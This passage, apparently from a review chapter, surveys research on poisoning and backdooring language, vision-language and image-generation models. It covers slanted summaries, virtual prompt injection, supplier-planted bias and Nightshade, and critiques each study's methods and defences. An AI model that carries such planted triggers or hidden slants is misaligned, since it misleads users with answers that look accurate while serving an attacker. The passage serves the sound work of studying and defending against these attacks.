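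It may matter more whether the examples make the category obvious. Ten poems that mention seven different years between them suggest "a year" and little else. Bruno Mars and Shawn Mendes could equally suggest musicians, celebrities or people with hit records. A model that learned one of these broader categories and wrote about a female singer would score nothing. If so, a category is easy to plant when a model would infer from the examples the same category the attacker had in mind.

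A poisoned model can pick up an unintended pattern. Sun and colleagues poisoned one model to mention Central American countries in verse, and it wrote "Costa Rica" in 52% of its responses and "shiny" in 74%. "Shiny" had appeared in three of the ten poisoned answers and in none of the 1,000 harmless ones.

Repetition is another possible explanation. In fixed mode, all ten poisoned examples used the same name, while in category mode they were split among three singers, so the model saw each name less often. In one experiment, on one model and the story-from-facts task, doubling the poison to 20 examples raised success from 2.0% to 16.8% for the singer category and from 4.8% to 28.6% for the fixed name. Models may therefore be able to generalise from names but need more examples to do so.

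The categories also differed in variety, because the poison contained seven years but only two or three members of each other category. An experiment with equal numbers of years, countries, birds and singers would help separate the effects of a category's structure and its variety.

### Hits that would have happened anyway

An unpoisoned model may still name a year in a story or mention an eagle in a poem. The researchers checked the unpoisoned models on the harmless tasks and found no mentions of the target words. They report no such check for the three target tasks, where chance mentions are more likely and would inflate the success rate.

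A response can contain the attacker's word by chance. Sun and colleagues found that their model already used the word "birds" when writing verse before any fine-tuning. One of their poisoned models used it in 92% of responses, but the poison may not have caused all of these uses.

Another experiment in *PoisonForge* gives a rough upper limit on chance hits for poems. Training three models to predict the instructions as well as the answers weakened the attack. For Qwen-2-7B, average success over all 16 versions fell to 4.4%, including any chance hits. Even if all the successes came from the eight category versions, their average would be 8.8%, so chance is unlikely to explain most of this model's category results under ordinary training. The limit is much looser for years alone, at about 35%, because only two of the 16 versions used the year category.

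No comparable limit is available for the task of expanding an event into a story, where the year category reached 82.3% and "1997" reached 23.2%. Accounts of events often include dates, so ordinary mentions may explain part of this gap. The same problem weakens the evidence of generalisation, since a year the model would have mentioned anyway will usually be one that was not in the poison.

The best control would be a model trained on the same harmless data plus ten ordinary poems or stories. Sun and colleagues trained controls of this kind, with the target task's original answers instead of the poisoned ones, but used them to check their detection method for false alarms.

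They also scored categories differently, accepting only members that had appeared in that model's poisoned examples. If the poison mentioned Guatemala and Costa Rica, a poem about Panama would count as a success in the original benchmark but not in the follow-up. The stricter rule removes some chance hits, but it also discards evidence that the model learned the category. Success rates for year attacks would probably fall the most, because most of the different years in their output had not appeared in the poisoned examples.

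### Longer answers

Average success on the poem task fell from 33.7% for answers of 100 words to 26.0% at 500 and 11.4% at 1,000. The researchers measured this only for a fixed word that appeared once in each poisoned answer. The result does not show that length reduces success equally for categories, and it is even weaker evidence about a slant that runs through a whole article.

PoisonForge suggests that one word has less influence on training when hundreds of others surround it. The researchers tested this on one model by restricting where the word could appear in the poisoned answers, while keeping the task and length the same. For "1997" in 1,000-word answers, success rose from 13.2% without the restriction to 32.2% or 45.6% with it, depending on the position, so length alone did not make the attack fail. However, since both restricted positions improved success, a predictable position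 may have helped the model learn, in addition to any effect of dilution.

Tasks that give the model more freedom may also be easier to poison. The poem task, which supplied a title of about three words, was the easiest to poison, and attacks generally succeeded less often on tasks that supplied more material. This pattern comes from only four tasks, including a dialogue task that the researchers added for the comparison.

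### Visual concepts as triggers

In *PoisonForge*, the category defines the output. The first attack in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* instead uses a concept as the trigger, so a visual feature in the image makes the model include a fixed phrase in its caption. The success rate again varied widely between concepts. With 1% of the training data poisoned, it was 35.7% for "curved", 51.5% for "gray", 69.0% for "thin", 90.2% for "wide" and 100% for "yellow".

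These results cover one model, BLIP-2, on one dataset, and probably few pictures per concept. In the paper's example, 30 of 1,000 test pictures score high enough to count as containing the trigger. With 30 pictures, a rate of 35.7% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. That margin is too small to explain the gap between "curved" and "yellow", but it makes a detailed ranking unreliable. Success also varied by dataset, with "dirt" reaching 100% on one and 61.5% on another.

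The researchers describe all these features as more abstract than objects such as dogs, but abstractness does not explain the variation, since gray and yellow are both colours. One possible explanation is that yellow stands out where it occurs, while most photographs contain something gray or curved. If many unpoisoned pictures show the feature to a lesser degree, the model may struggle to learn the cut-off that separates them from the poisoned ones. The researchers do not test this explanation.

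The attacker also has more power here than in the other benchmark, because they control the training procedure and can give poisoned examples extra weight. The results show that some visual concepts work better than others as triggers, but not what an attacker could achieve by contributing data alone.

The paper's second attack, which also requires control of training, stops a model from correctly naming a concept in its output, for example by making it call a cat a dog. The attack succeeds if the clean model's caption contains the word for that concept and the attacked model's caption does not. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the success rate was 98.8% for "black" and 89.2% for "red", but 47.1% for "shirt".

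A caption that lacks the expected word may still describe the right concept. The researchers used a language model to sort the 174 captions counted as successes for "cat" on the largest dataset. Of these, 126 replaced the cat with something else, 22 left the animal out, and 26 (about 15%) still described a cat, using a synonym such as "kitten". The researchers give no such breakdown for colours, which a caption can easily omit without being wrong.

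### What a word list leaves out

A longer list of acceptable words could include "kitten" and "Guatemalan". A stance is harder to list because it depends on how the words fit together. An article can contain the word "Guatemala" whether it praises the country, condemns it or mentions it in passing. It can also favour a politician by leaving out a scandal, and then there is no word to find. Shadowcast's persuasion target is also a claim about the food rather than a particular word.

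Lengthening the target does not solve this problem. Sun and colleagues added attacks in which the model had to insert a full sentence, such as "The next year is 1997." A sentence like this is longer than a country's name but is a narrower target than a category, because only one wording counts as a success.

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) give an example closer to a stance in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*. They also poisoned particular tasks without a trigger phrase, but their goals included advertising and manipulated narratives. In the example, a customer complains that a product's thin glass broke and cut their feet. The model accurately summarises the complaint, then recommends looking for alternatives on "Gibble Shopping". A word search for the brand name would find this advertisement, but it would also find a summary that warned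 readers to avoid the shop, so telling the two apart depends on what the sentence means.

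## Slanted answers about a chosen subject

A slant has no fixed wording to search for. In model spinning, which makes a summariser favourable when an article contains a chosen name, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore use a sentiment classifier to recognise it. They write the meta-task as a predicate, which is a test with a yes-or-no answer:

$$t^*_{\text{meta}} : \mathcal{Y} \to \{0, 1\}$$

Here *Y* is the set of texts the model could write. The test gives 1 if a text meets the attacker's goal, for instance because the classifier labels a summary positive, and 0 otherwise.

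### Why a slanted summary need not be a bad one

A summariser can give the attacker what they want and still be accurate. Two careful journalists would summarise the same article in different words and stress different points, and neither need be wrong. Some acceptable summaries are more flattering than others, and spinning makes the model favour those. A classifier has only one correct label for a hostile film review, so it makes an error if a trigger causes it to label the review positive.

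Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that spinning is impossible when a task has only one correct answer, such as labelling the part of speech of each word in a sentence. When many answers are acceptable, a spun answer can be one of them, so defences that look for a trigger that turns correct answers into incorrect ones miss it.

The researchers let their attacker control the training because suitable poisoned examples might not exist. Nobody has written hundreds of favourable summaries about an unknown politician or an unreleased product, so the attacker would have to write them by hand. The researchers instead connected a sentiment classifier to the summariser during training and rewarded positive summaries of articles that contained the trigger. They also rewarded similarity to human-written summaries and discouraged the slant on articles without the trigger.

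### Summaries, translations and free text

The main experiments used BART, a summariser with 140 million parameters, and a collection of BBC news articles. The researchers replaced a name in each test article with a trigger, usually the word "Bolshevik". They measured quality with ROUGE-1, a score out of 100 for how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

With a positive spin, the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3% on articles containing the trigger, while ROUGE-1 fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. On articles without the trigger, the share was 40.3%, about the same as for the original model. A negative spin raised the share of negative summaries from 58.8% to 73.6%. Training models to write insulting summaries raised the share of those from 8.0% to 21.4%, and training them to suggest that something was a success raised the share of such summaries from 14.6%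 to 43.4%.

A steady ROUGE score shows that a summary is still about the article, but not that it is fair or true. In one example, the original model's summary of a story about an escaped lion scored 47.6, while a model spun towards insults called the animal "a lazy lion" and scored 56.2. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, an earlier paper by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), includes two summaries of a story about the tyre company Michelin buying a smaller business. The ordinary summary gives the price as undisclosed and the spun one gives it as £1.5 billion, so at least one is wrong, but the difference would barely change the ROUGE score.

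The sentiment scores have two weaknesses. The researchers scored the summaries with the same classifier they had used in training, so the model may have learned to exploit that classifier's quirks. The classifier also measured the sentiment of the whole summary rather than its attitude to the trigger. For example, one summary from a positively spun model describes "a badass lion", which praises the lion rather than the subject the attacker wanted to promote.

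The slant was stronger in tasks that gave the model more freedom. When the researchers spun GPT-2, an early text generator, to continue news articles in a positive tone, the share of positive outputs rose from 48.3% to 94.4%, though the published examples are clumsy and repeat the word "fantastic" many times. In German-to-English translation, which left less room for slant, positive outputs rose from 31.2% to 53.6%, but BLEU, a similar overlap score for translations, fell from 39.4 to 32.1. The researchers attribute this mainly to the short test passages, where changing one word can change the meaning. A sentence also has fewer acceptable translations than a long article has acceptable summaries.

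The attack failed on many articles that were too grim for any coherent summary to be positive. On a set of patents, it failed differently, by altering summaries even when the trigger was absent. The original model's summaries were positive 83.6% of the time, but without the trigger the spun model's were positive only 44.3% of the time. The part of the training that discourages positive summaries in such cases was probably too strong.

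The gain in positive summaries also depended on the trigger. Across 15 other words and names, it ranged from 8.4 percentage points for "David Attenborough" to 29.5 for "Mozilla". Invented names worked about as well as common ones, so an attacker could prepare a slant before its subject becomes known. In a test of a method for detecting spun models, a model with "Twitter" as its trigger also reacted unusually strongly to "Facebook". This is weak evidence that the slant had attached partly to the kind of company and not just to the letters of its name.

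An attacker who has a spun model can use it to generate the poisoned examples that were previously missing. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used one to generate 79,960 positive summaries and added them to the 204,045 clean training examples. A fresh model trained on the mixture gave positive summaries 53.7% of the time when the trigger was present. The increase was about half of what direct control of the training achieved, even though over a quarter of the data was poisoned.

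### An instruction that nobody typed

Two years later, language models could write slanted text on request, which made poisoning by data alone much easier. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used such text to make a chatbot slant its answers about a chosen subject. As in *PoisonForge*, the attacker can only add a small number of questions and answers to a fine-tuning dataset.

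The poisoned model is meant to behave as if someone had added an instruction to the user's question, such as to describe Joe Biden negatively. The paper calls this absent instruction a virtual prompt. If *X<sub>t</sub>* is the set of all questions about the chosen subject and *p* is the virtual prompt, the attacker wants the model *M* to behave as follows:

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the response to } x \text{ followed by } p & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{the response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

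The instruction never appears in the planted examples. Each example pairs an ordinary question with an answer written to follow the instruction, and the model has to learn what the answers have in common.

A poisoned model can give a slanted answer without saying anything false. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how well a mayor has handled transport. An unpoisoned model might accurately answer that the mayor built a tram line that now carries 30,000 passengers a day, although it opened a year late and fares have since risen by 5%. A poisoned one might leave out the passenger numbers and answer that people waited an extra year for the mayor's tram line and now pay 5% more to travel.

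A fact-checker could confirm every statement in both answers. The second leaves out the number of passengers and describes the rest as a burden on the public. Someone who read only the second answer would have no reason to suspect anything was missing.

### How far the opinions moved

Yan and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of Alpaca, an open chatbot with seven billion parameters. They replaced 520 of the 52,000 examples, or 1%, with slanted answers about one subject, and trained a separate model for each subject and direction of slant. ChatGPT then judged whether the answers to 200 new questions were positive, neutral or negative towards the subject. Rating the attitude towards the subject fits the attacker's goal better than rating the mood of the whole text.

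| Subject | Negative answers, clean control | Negative answers, negative poison | Positive answers, clean control | Positive answers, positive poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 82.5% | 93.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 97.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 35.5% | 73.0% |

As a second control, the researchers trained models on the same added questions with ordinary answers. The share of negative answers stayed between 0.5% and 8.5%, so the change came from the slant rather than from extra training on the subject.

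Even much smaller amounts of poison had a visible effect. With 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the data, 40% of answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples the figure was 26%. Using more than 520 examples did not raise the share of negative answers further. Yan and colleagues suggest that some of the test questions leave no room for criticism, such as one asking which president Biden served under as vice president. The larger model that wrote the poison gave negative answers 44% of the time when explicitly told to be negative, so the poisoned model had roughly reached the highest rate possible on this test.

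The researchers used the same method to teach Alpaca to insert a fixed, harmless line of code whenever it wrote a Python program. It took about 260 poisoned examples to have any effect, ten times the smallest number that slanted its answers about Biden. They suggest that the line was hard to learn because it was unrelated to the question and could appear anywhere in the program. A slant, by contrast, comes from the subject itself and can affect every sentence.

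Part of the difference may come from Alpaca's dataset, which already contained 131 examples about Python but only seven that mentioned Biden. Honest examples weaken the attack, which *PoisonForge* did not establish. With 260 poisoned examples about Biden, adding the same number of honest ones cut the share of negative answers from 44.5% to 21.5%, and adding twice as many cut it to 13.0%. A developer could therefore protect a few well-known subjects by including many honest examples about each, but could hardly do so for every politician and company.

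### Neighbouring subjects and signs of poor quality

Yan and colleagues found very little spillover when they asked the negatively poisoned models the same kinds of question about 27 other subjects. After the attack on Biden, negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36.0% for Donald Trump. The largest increase came after the attack on OpenAI, when negative answers about its rival DeepMind rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. If there were 200 questions for each subject, that is about 11 extra negative answers, which could be chance across 27 comparisons.

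The attack reduced the quality of answers about the chosen subject, as rated by GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 10. The clean model's answers about Biden averaged 7.3, and the negatively poisoned model's averaged 5.3. On general questions the averages were 5.1 and 5.0. GPT-4 often rated the slanted answers as worse, although a slanted answer can in principle be a good one. The researchers read some of the answers themselves and thought that people would find the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources.

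They based a defence on the loss of quality, having ChatGPT rate every training example and discarding those with low scores. This reduced the share of poisoned examples from 1% to 0.03% for the negative attack on OpenAI, but only to 0.70% for the negative attack on abortion. For the positive attack on Biden, the share rose to 1.14% because the filter removed clean examples at a slightly higher rate than poisoned ones. The filter also discarded more than four-fifths of the whole dataset.

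### When the supplier is the attacker

Yan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a model's developer could also be the attacker. A developer who plants the slant in training doesn't need to give the chatbot a hidden instruction each time it answers. Users sometimes trick chatbots into revealing such instructions, and reviewers can find them in the logs.

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) examined this case in more than 1,000 evaluations. Their attacker fine-tunes an open model and uploads it to a sharing site such as Hugging Face, where people download models knowing little about how they were trained. The attacker could poison the entire dataset instead of hiding a few bad examples among thousands of good ones. The finished model only has to score well enough on standard tests for people to want it.

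The researchers compared token triggers, which are particular words such as "truck" or "honestly", with topic triggers, which cover any question about a subject. They used Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023, and the same three subjects as Yan and colleagues. They poisoned between 5% and 100% of the training examples. In half the experiments, they combined an ordinary answer with a slanted one in each planted answer, to test whether this made the slant harder to remove.

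GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each output from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the rating by ten. The original model scored 0.13. The table gives the average over all subjects and amounts of poison.

| Attack | Trigger | Negative bias, slanted answers only | Negative bias, combined answers | Positive bias, slanted answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Tokens | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
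| EmbedX | Tokens | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Preference training (DPO) | Topic | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better than token triggers at inducing negative bias. They suggest that a token trigger mainly changes the parts of the model connected to that token, while a topic trigger changes the model more widely.

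The table supports this conclusion only moderately. Virtual prompt injection did best by a wide margin, but it was the only attack trained on answers from GPT-4, a much more capable model. The others used answers from Llama-2 itself, and the researchers think this difference explains virtual prompt injection's lead. Ordinary fine-tuning, which also has a topic trigger, did no better on average than the token attacks. Its average stayed close to the original model's score until the whole dataset was poisoned, when it jumped to 0.42.

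Preference training's highest score, 0.61 for Biden, came from a model that got only 21% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which the original model got 46% and random guessing would get 25%. A model this damaged would attract few users, so the supplier would have failed despite the strong slant. With combined answers, preference training damaged the model less and still produced somewhat more negativity than the token attacks. This is the best evidence in the table that the trigger itself gives an advantage.

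The researchers did not test opinions on neighbouring subjects, so they could have missed a model that had become hostile to everyone.

### Why praise looked harder to plant

None of the attacks produced much positive bias. In the best single result, the negativity score fell from 0.13 to 0.10. Yan and colleagues had already suggested one reason, that the unpoisoned models were so positive that there was little room for improvement.

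Das and colleagues add that positive answers may be harder for the model to learn. They measured the perplexity of the training answers, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. A perplexity of 5 is roughly equivalent to choosing among five equally likely tokens at each step. For the original Llama-2, the negative answers about Biden had an average perplexity of 5.39 and the positive ones 7.24. The gap was similar for OpenAI, at 6.03 against 7.53, and smaller for abortion, at 5.59 against 6.07. Since the model already assigned the negative answers higher probability, the same amount of training should shift it further toward negative answers than toward positive ones.

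The two explanations are hard to reconcile. A model that is already positive would presumably assign positive answers a higher probability, not a lower one. The scoring may account for some of this. GPT-5-nano rated only negativity and gave zero to a text with none. A neutral answer and a very positive one could both score close to zero, so a change from neutrality to praise might barely change the score.

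The earlier results suggest that praise is not always harder to plant than criticism. Yan and colleagues, who counted positive answers separately, raised their share by 37.5 percentage points on abortion, where the clean model was often neutral, while their negative attack gained only 22 points. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also shifted news summaries further with positive spin than with negative, and those summaries were mostly negative to begin with. How far the original outputs can still shift in each direction seems to matter at least as much as the direction itself.

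Das and colleagues also tested two ways of removing the slant. Both reduced it, but CROW, which retrains the suspect model to keep its internal processing stable, lowered the model's MMLU score, and CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens using a second, trusted model, roughly doubled the computing needed. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), who invented CROW, reported more encouraging results in *CROW*. They cut one sentiment attack's success rate from 65% to 0.53% without making the model less helpful, but they had poisoned less than 1% of the data, whereas a malicious supplier can poison all of it.

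### A slant that spreads to other subjects

The attacks above aim to change a model's answers on one subject and try to leave its other answers unchanged. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) studied whether a political leaning learned on one subject affects a model's answers on others. They had GPT-4 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six subjects in US politics. The answers were under 100 words and did not name the leaning. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on up to about 1,000 answers from a single subject, after removing questions that touched on any of the other five.

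GPT-4 classified the finished models' answers as left, neutral or right. The score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. The table shows the scores for the five subjects not in the training examples, before and after training on right-leaning answers about race.

| Subject of the questions | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after |
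|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.11 | 0.83 | −0.06 | 0.39 |
| Economy and inequality | −0.78 | 0.84 | −0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.85 | 0.45 | −0.78 | 0.12 |
| Immigration | −0.29 | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Science | −0.52 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

A small number of examples could have a large effect. Training Llama-2 on 100 left-leaning answers about gender moved its score on immigration to about −0.7. Training it on 100 right-leaning answers left its immigration score almost unchanged but shifted its scores on the economy and race. Slanted answers still moved the model substantially even when 1,000 of them were mixed with 52,000 general examples.

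Training on right-leaning answers about immigration moved GPT-3.5 strongly to the right on guns, but slightly to the left for Llama-2, whose score fell from −0.06 to −0.25.

GPT-4 had written the training answers, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the models had merely picked up phrases that it would rate as partisan. They used a different set of 62 questions, from the political compass test, and had another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, rate the answers. GPT-3.5 still moved to the right by 0.63 to 0.89, depending on the training subject. Llama-2 moved to the right by only 0.03 to 0.34, so the evidence for a general rightward shift is much weaker in that model. Its leftward shifts held up better, at 0.52 to 0.71.

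The effect may also be exaggerated because the researchers instructed the model, in their template for generating responses, to reflect a distinct political ideology. Someone asking an everyday question would not give that instruction and might get a more neutral answer. GPT-4's classifications seem fairly sound for clear cases. Three human annotators each agreed with GPT-4 at a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 to 0.73, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. One annotator's labels matched GPT-4's well for left and right but poorly for neutral, so small measured shifts towards or away from neutrality are less reliable.

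Virtual prompt injection had a much narrower effect than this. After the model learned to criticise abortion, its share of negative answers fell by half a percentage point on both affirmative action and LGBTQ+ rights. Those shares should have risen if it had also learned to be conservative. Dilution of the slanted answers by other training data cannot fully explain the difference, because Chen and colleagues found that the slant spread even when slanted answers made up about 2% of the data, twice the share that Yan and colleagues used.

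The planted examples may explain the difference. Hostile answers about abortion all share an obvious verdict, whereas right-leaning answers to hundreds of varied questions about race do not, and a political leaning may be the simplest pattern that fits them all. People who hold conservative views on race often hold them on guns and taxes too, so these views would have appeared together in the model's pre-training data. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, how far a slant spreads depends on what the planted answers have in common as well as on their subject, and an attacker who chose them carelessly could change far more of the model's opinions than intended.

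## Nightshade and concepts in image generators

Planted associations can also spread to related words in image generators. Nightshade, a tool from University of Chicago computer scientists, lets artists alter their pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns to associate a word with the wrong kind of image. Someone who asks for a dog may then get a cat, and so may someone who asks for a puppy. The researchers described the method in 2023 and released a free program in January 2024 to deter companies from copying art from the web without permission.

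### How a model learns what a dog looks like

Most text-to-image models use diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to remove it using the caption as a guide. A text encoder turns the caption into numbers and gives similar numbers to words with similar meanings. After training on many pictures with "dog" in their captions, the model tends to produce ears, fur and four legs when it removes noise using that word as a guide. To draw a new dog, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

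An image generator learns what the word "dog" means almost entirely from pictures of dogs, so an attacker who targets that word only has to outweigh those pictures, not the whole dataset. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) call this concept sparsity in *Nightshade*. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of about 600 million captioned pictures, they found that more than 92% of the concepts they counted each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, which is at most about 240,000 pictures.

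The proportion of poisoned pictures depends heavily on which pictures are counted. The researchers trained one of their test models on a million pictures, of which an average of 2,260 related to each concept they attacked. Five hundred poisoned pictures would make up 0.05% of that dataset but about 18% of the pictures related to the concept. When the researchers added 500 openly mislabelled pictures, such as cats with captions about dogs, the attack succeeded 77% of the time by an automated test and 82% by human judgement.

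### Real dogs that teach the model about cats

Openly mislabelled pictures are easy to catch, so Nightshade, like Shadowcast, pairs accurate captions with pictures that look normal to people. Slight alterations give a picture of a dog, for example, the features of a cat. In the Chicago team's tests, a check for captions that don't fit their pictures caught most of the mislabelled pictures but fewer than half of Nightshade's.

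The poisoned pictures reinforce each other because they all train the model toward the same wrong concept. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* gives the example of a model that learns to represent cars as cows, with four legs and a tail. Each picture poisons one concept. The artist confirms a single word for the picture's main subject, and the guide advises putting that word in the caption or near the picture online.

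Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small number of captioned pictures to the training data but has no access to the training itself. The attacker prepares the pictures with a public image generator, which may differ from the one the victim trains. When the two generators differed in tests, the success rate fell but stayed above 70%.

The researchers attacked 121 concepts, both everyday objects and art styles, in four models. They trained one from scratch on the million pictures. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, had already been trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, and the researchers trained them further on 100,000 clean pictures plus the poison.

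The Nightshade paper measured the attack's success in two ways. The automated test used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to check whether the generated picture showed what the prompt asked for. In the human test, 185 people rated how accurately the prompt described the picture, and a low rating counted as a success for the attack. If an attack is meant to make prompts for a dog produce a cat, the human test measures only whether the picture fails to show a dog. A shapeless animal would also count as a success, so the test is a better measure for an attacker who wants to damage the model than for one who wants a particular replacement.

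Against the three pre-trained models, attacks with about 750 mislabelled pictures succeeded 85% of the time. Nightshade succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 pictures, and more than 84% of the time with 200.

The pre-trained models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 clean pictures of each concept, far more than the number of poisoned ones. But the poisoned pictures were added later, in a much smaller batch of data that contained few other pictures of the concept. The experiment shows that developers are vulnerable when they update a finished model with newly collected pictures, but not that 100 poisoned pictures would be enough if they were mixed with hundreds of millions of others in the original training run.

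### From "dog" to "puppy"

Shan and colleagues found that poisoning "dog" also corrupted the untargeted words "puppy" and "husky". They list "wolf" as another close neighbour but don't report that it was corrupted. The text encoder gives related words similar numbers, so training that changes how the model responds to one word also affects the others. The same property lets a model trained on clean data draw a reasonable husky after seeing only a few.

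To measure this spillover, the researchers sorted other concepts by their distance from the poisoned one in the text encoder's embedding space. The table gives the average success rates for SDXL at three amounts of poison, as measured by the automated test.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
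| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning affected the nearest concepts almost as strongly as the target. The 5% for distant concepts is probably mostly ordinary error, since an unpoisoned generator also makes some pictures that CLIP fails to recognise.

Poisoning a concept can affect prompts that don't mention it. After the researchers poisoned "fantasy art", the model also drew the wrong thing when they asked for a dragon or for a painting by Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist. A filter that looked for the word "fantasy" in users' prompts would miss part of the damage.

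These effects help someone who wants to make a model worse. Artists who poison pictures of dogs also damage the model's pictures of puppies and huskies, and artists who poison different but related subjects add to one another's effect. The researchers also poisoned many unrelated concepts at once, with 100 pictures each. After they had poisoned 250 concepts, SDXL scored worse than AttnGAN, a much older generator, on picture quality and match to the prompt. At 500 concepts, its scores were close to those for random noise. That took 50,000 poisoned pictures, so volume may explain part of the drop in scores.

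Spillover is a problem for an attacker who wants a precise change. *Meet Nightshade* (Keegan, 2023), an interview with the Nightshade paper's lead author, Shawn Shan, covers two commercial uses that the paper proposes. A car maker could make generators draw Teslas when people ask for luxury cars, or a company such as Disney could make them replace its characters with generic ones. If requests for taxis and vans also produced Teslas, users would notice and the developer would have more evidence for tracing the cause.

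The table also suggests that stronger attacks are less precise. Going from 100 poisoned pictures to 300 raised success by 12 percentage points on the target, but by 33 points on concepts at a distance of 6 to 9. An attacker who wants to affect only the target would therefore do better to use fewer poisoned pictures, while one who wants to damage the model more broadly has good reason to add more.

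### Poisoning as protest

Websites can ask companies not to collect their pictures, but MediaNama (2024) quotes Nightshade's developers as saying that model trainers have disregarded such opt-out lists and can do so without consequences, because nobody can reliably identify who ignored them. The developers say they aim to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures, not to break models. A trainer who can't tell the altered pictures from the rest must either check every picture or risk a damaged model, and may decide that licensing pictures from artists is cheaper.

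Ben Zhao, who leads the project, said on the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains that Nightshade was meant to give "a little bit of teeth to copyright". According to The Week's *Nightshade*, people downloaded the tool more than 250,000 times in five days. But the download count is weak evidence of how many altered pictures reached a training set, and Nightshade cannot affect pictures that companies had already collected.

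Breen reports in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* that some critics liken Nightshade to illegal hacking. Allard School of Law's *Protective Poison* argues that repairing the damage could divert resources from other projects, and that the tool may simply push companies to build better scrapers. Nightshade may also harm people who took nothing from the artist, such as users who get useless pictures from a poisoned generator.

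Shan accepts that Nightshade may cause some collateral damage, but he told Keegan that it was worth it because artists have so little power against large companies. He also said the tool could help small and medium-sized game studios protect their work. A defender of Nightshade could add that the poison affects only those who train on the pictures, and that a developer who asks first can get clean copies.

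That defence works less well for shared datasets. The user guide advises artists not to label their pictures as poisoned, because trainers would then filter them out. Leaving out the label helps the deterrent work against companies that ignore artists' wishes, but it also exposes people who would have respected those wishes, such as a university group that downloads a public dataset and gets no warning.

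Shan pointed out to Keegan that an artist can still benefit if a company detects the altered pictures and discards them, because the company has then stopped training on work the artist didn't want it to use. The artist loses only if the company can remove the alterations and train on the pictures anyway.

### Newer models and better cleaning tools

SDXL was the newest Stable Diffusion model when Shan and colleagues tested it. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to doubt that their results apply to later systems, but most of the evidence is indirect.

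Poisons may not always transfer from one model to another. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) studied poisons against textual inversion, a method that teaches an existing generator a new concept from a few pictures. Most of the poisons prepared with Stable Diffusion 1.5 had no effect on SDXL, and the researchers aren't sure why. The poisons and the kind of training differed from those in the Nightshade paper, so the finding doesn't contradict that paper's transfer rates. But it suggests that artists can't assume that pictures prepared with one generation of models will affect the next.

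Software can detect Nightshade's alterations more easily than people can see them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) analysed pictures treated with Nightshade and with Glaze, a tool from the same Chicago team that disguises an artist's style. The alterations followed regular patterns tied to the content of each picture, and software could detect them consistently. Applying several protections one after another made the patterns easier to detect. The user guide allows artists to apply Nightshade and then Glaze, so artists who use both for more protection may make their pictures easier to identify as protected.

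Once an alteration is detected, it can sometimes be removed. Martin and colleagues describe LightShed, a 2025 system from Foerster and colleagues that learns to reconstruct the alteration and then subtracts it from the picture. LightShed worked on several kinds of protection, including alterations like Nightshade's, but *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that it failed to remove Mist, another protection tool.

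The same study suggests that cleaning a picture may no longer need a specialised system. Participants compared results from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, with those from LightShed and from noisy upscaling, which adds noise to a picture and then uses a model to restore the detail. They judged GPT-4o's pictures less noisy, and a better fit to the intended concept in 87% to 100% of pairs.

These findings show that a company with a cleaning tool has an advantage over the artist. The company can store altered pictures and clean them years later with better software, while the artist can't change a copy that someone else already holds. According to MediaNama, Nightshade's developers warned that it was unlikely to remain effective over long periods. None of the findings shows how often a current generator draws a cat when asked for a dog after training on pictures altered with Nightshade.

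### Changing what appears together

Nightshade targets a concept, since it affects dogs of every breed and pose, but its goal is still to substitute one thing for another, which makes it closer to a label attack than to a persuasion attack. Anyone who asks for a dog and gets a cat can see the mistake. The luxury-car proposal is a partial exception. A Tesla is an acceptable answer to a request for a luxury car, so only someone who looked at many results would notice that other makes were missing.

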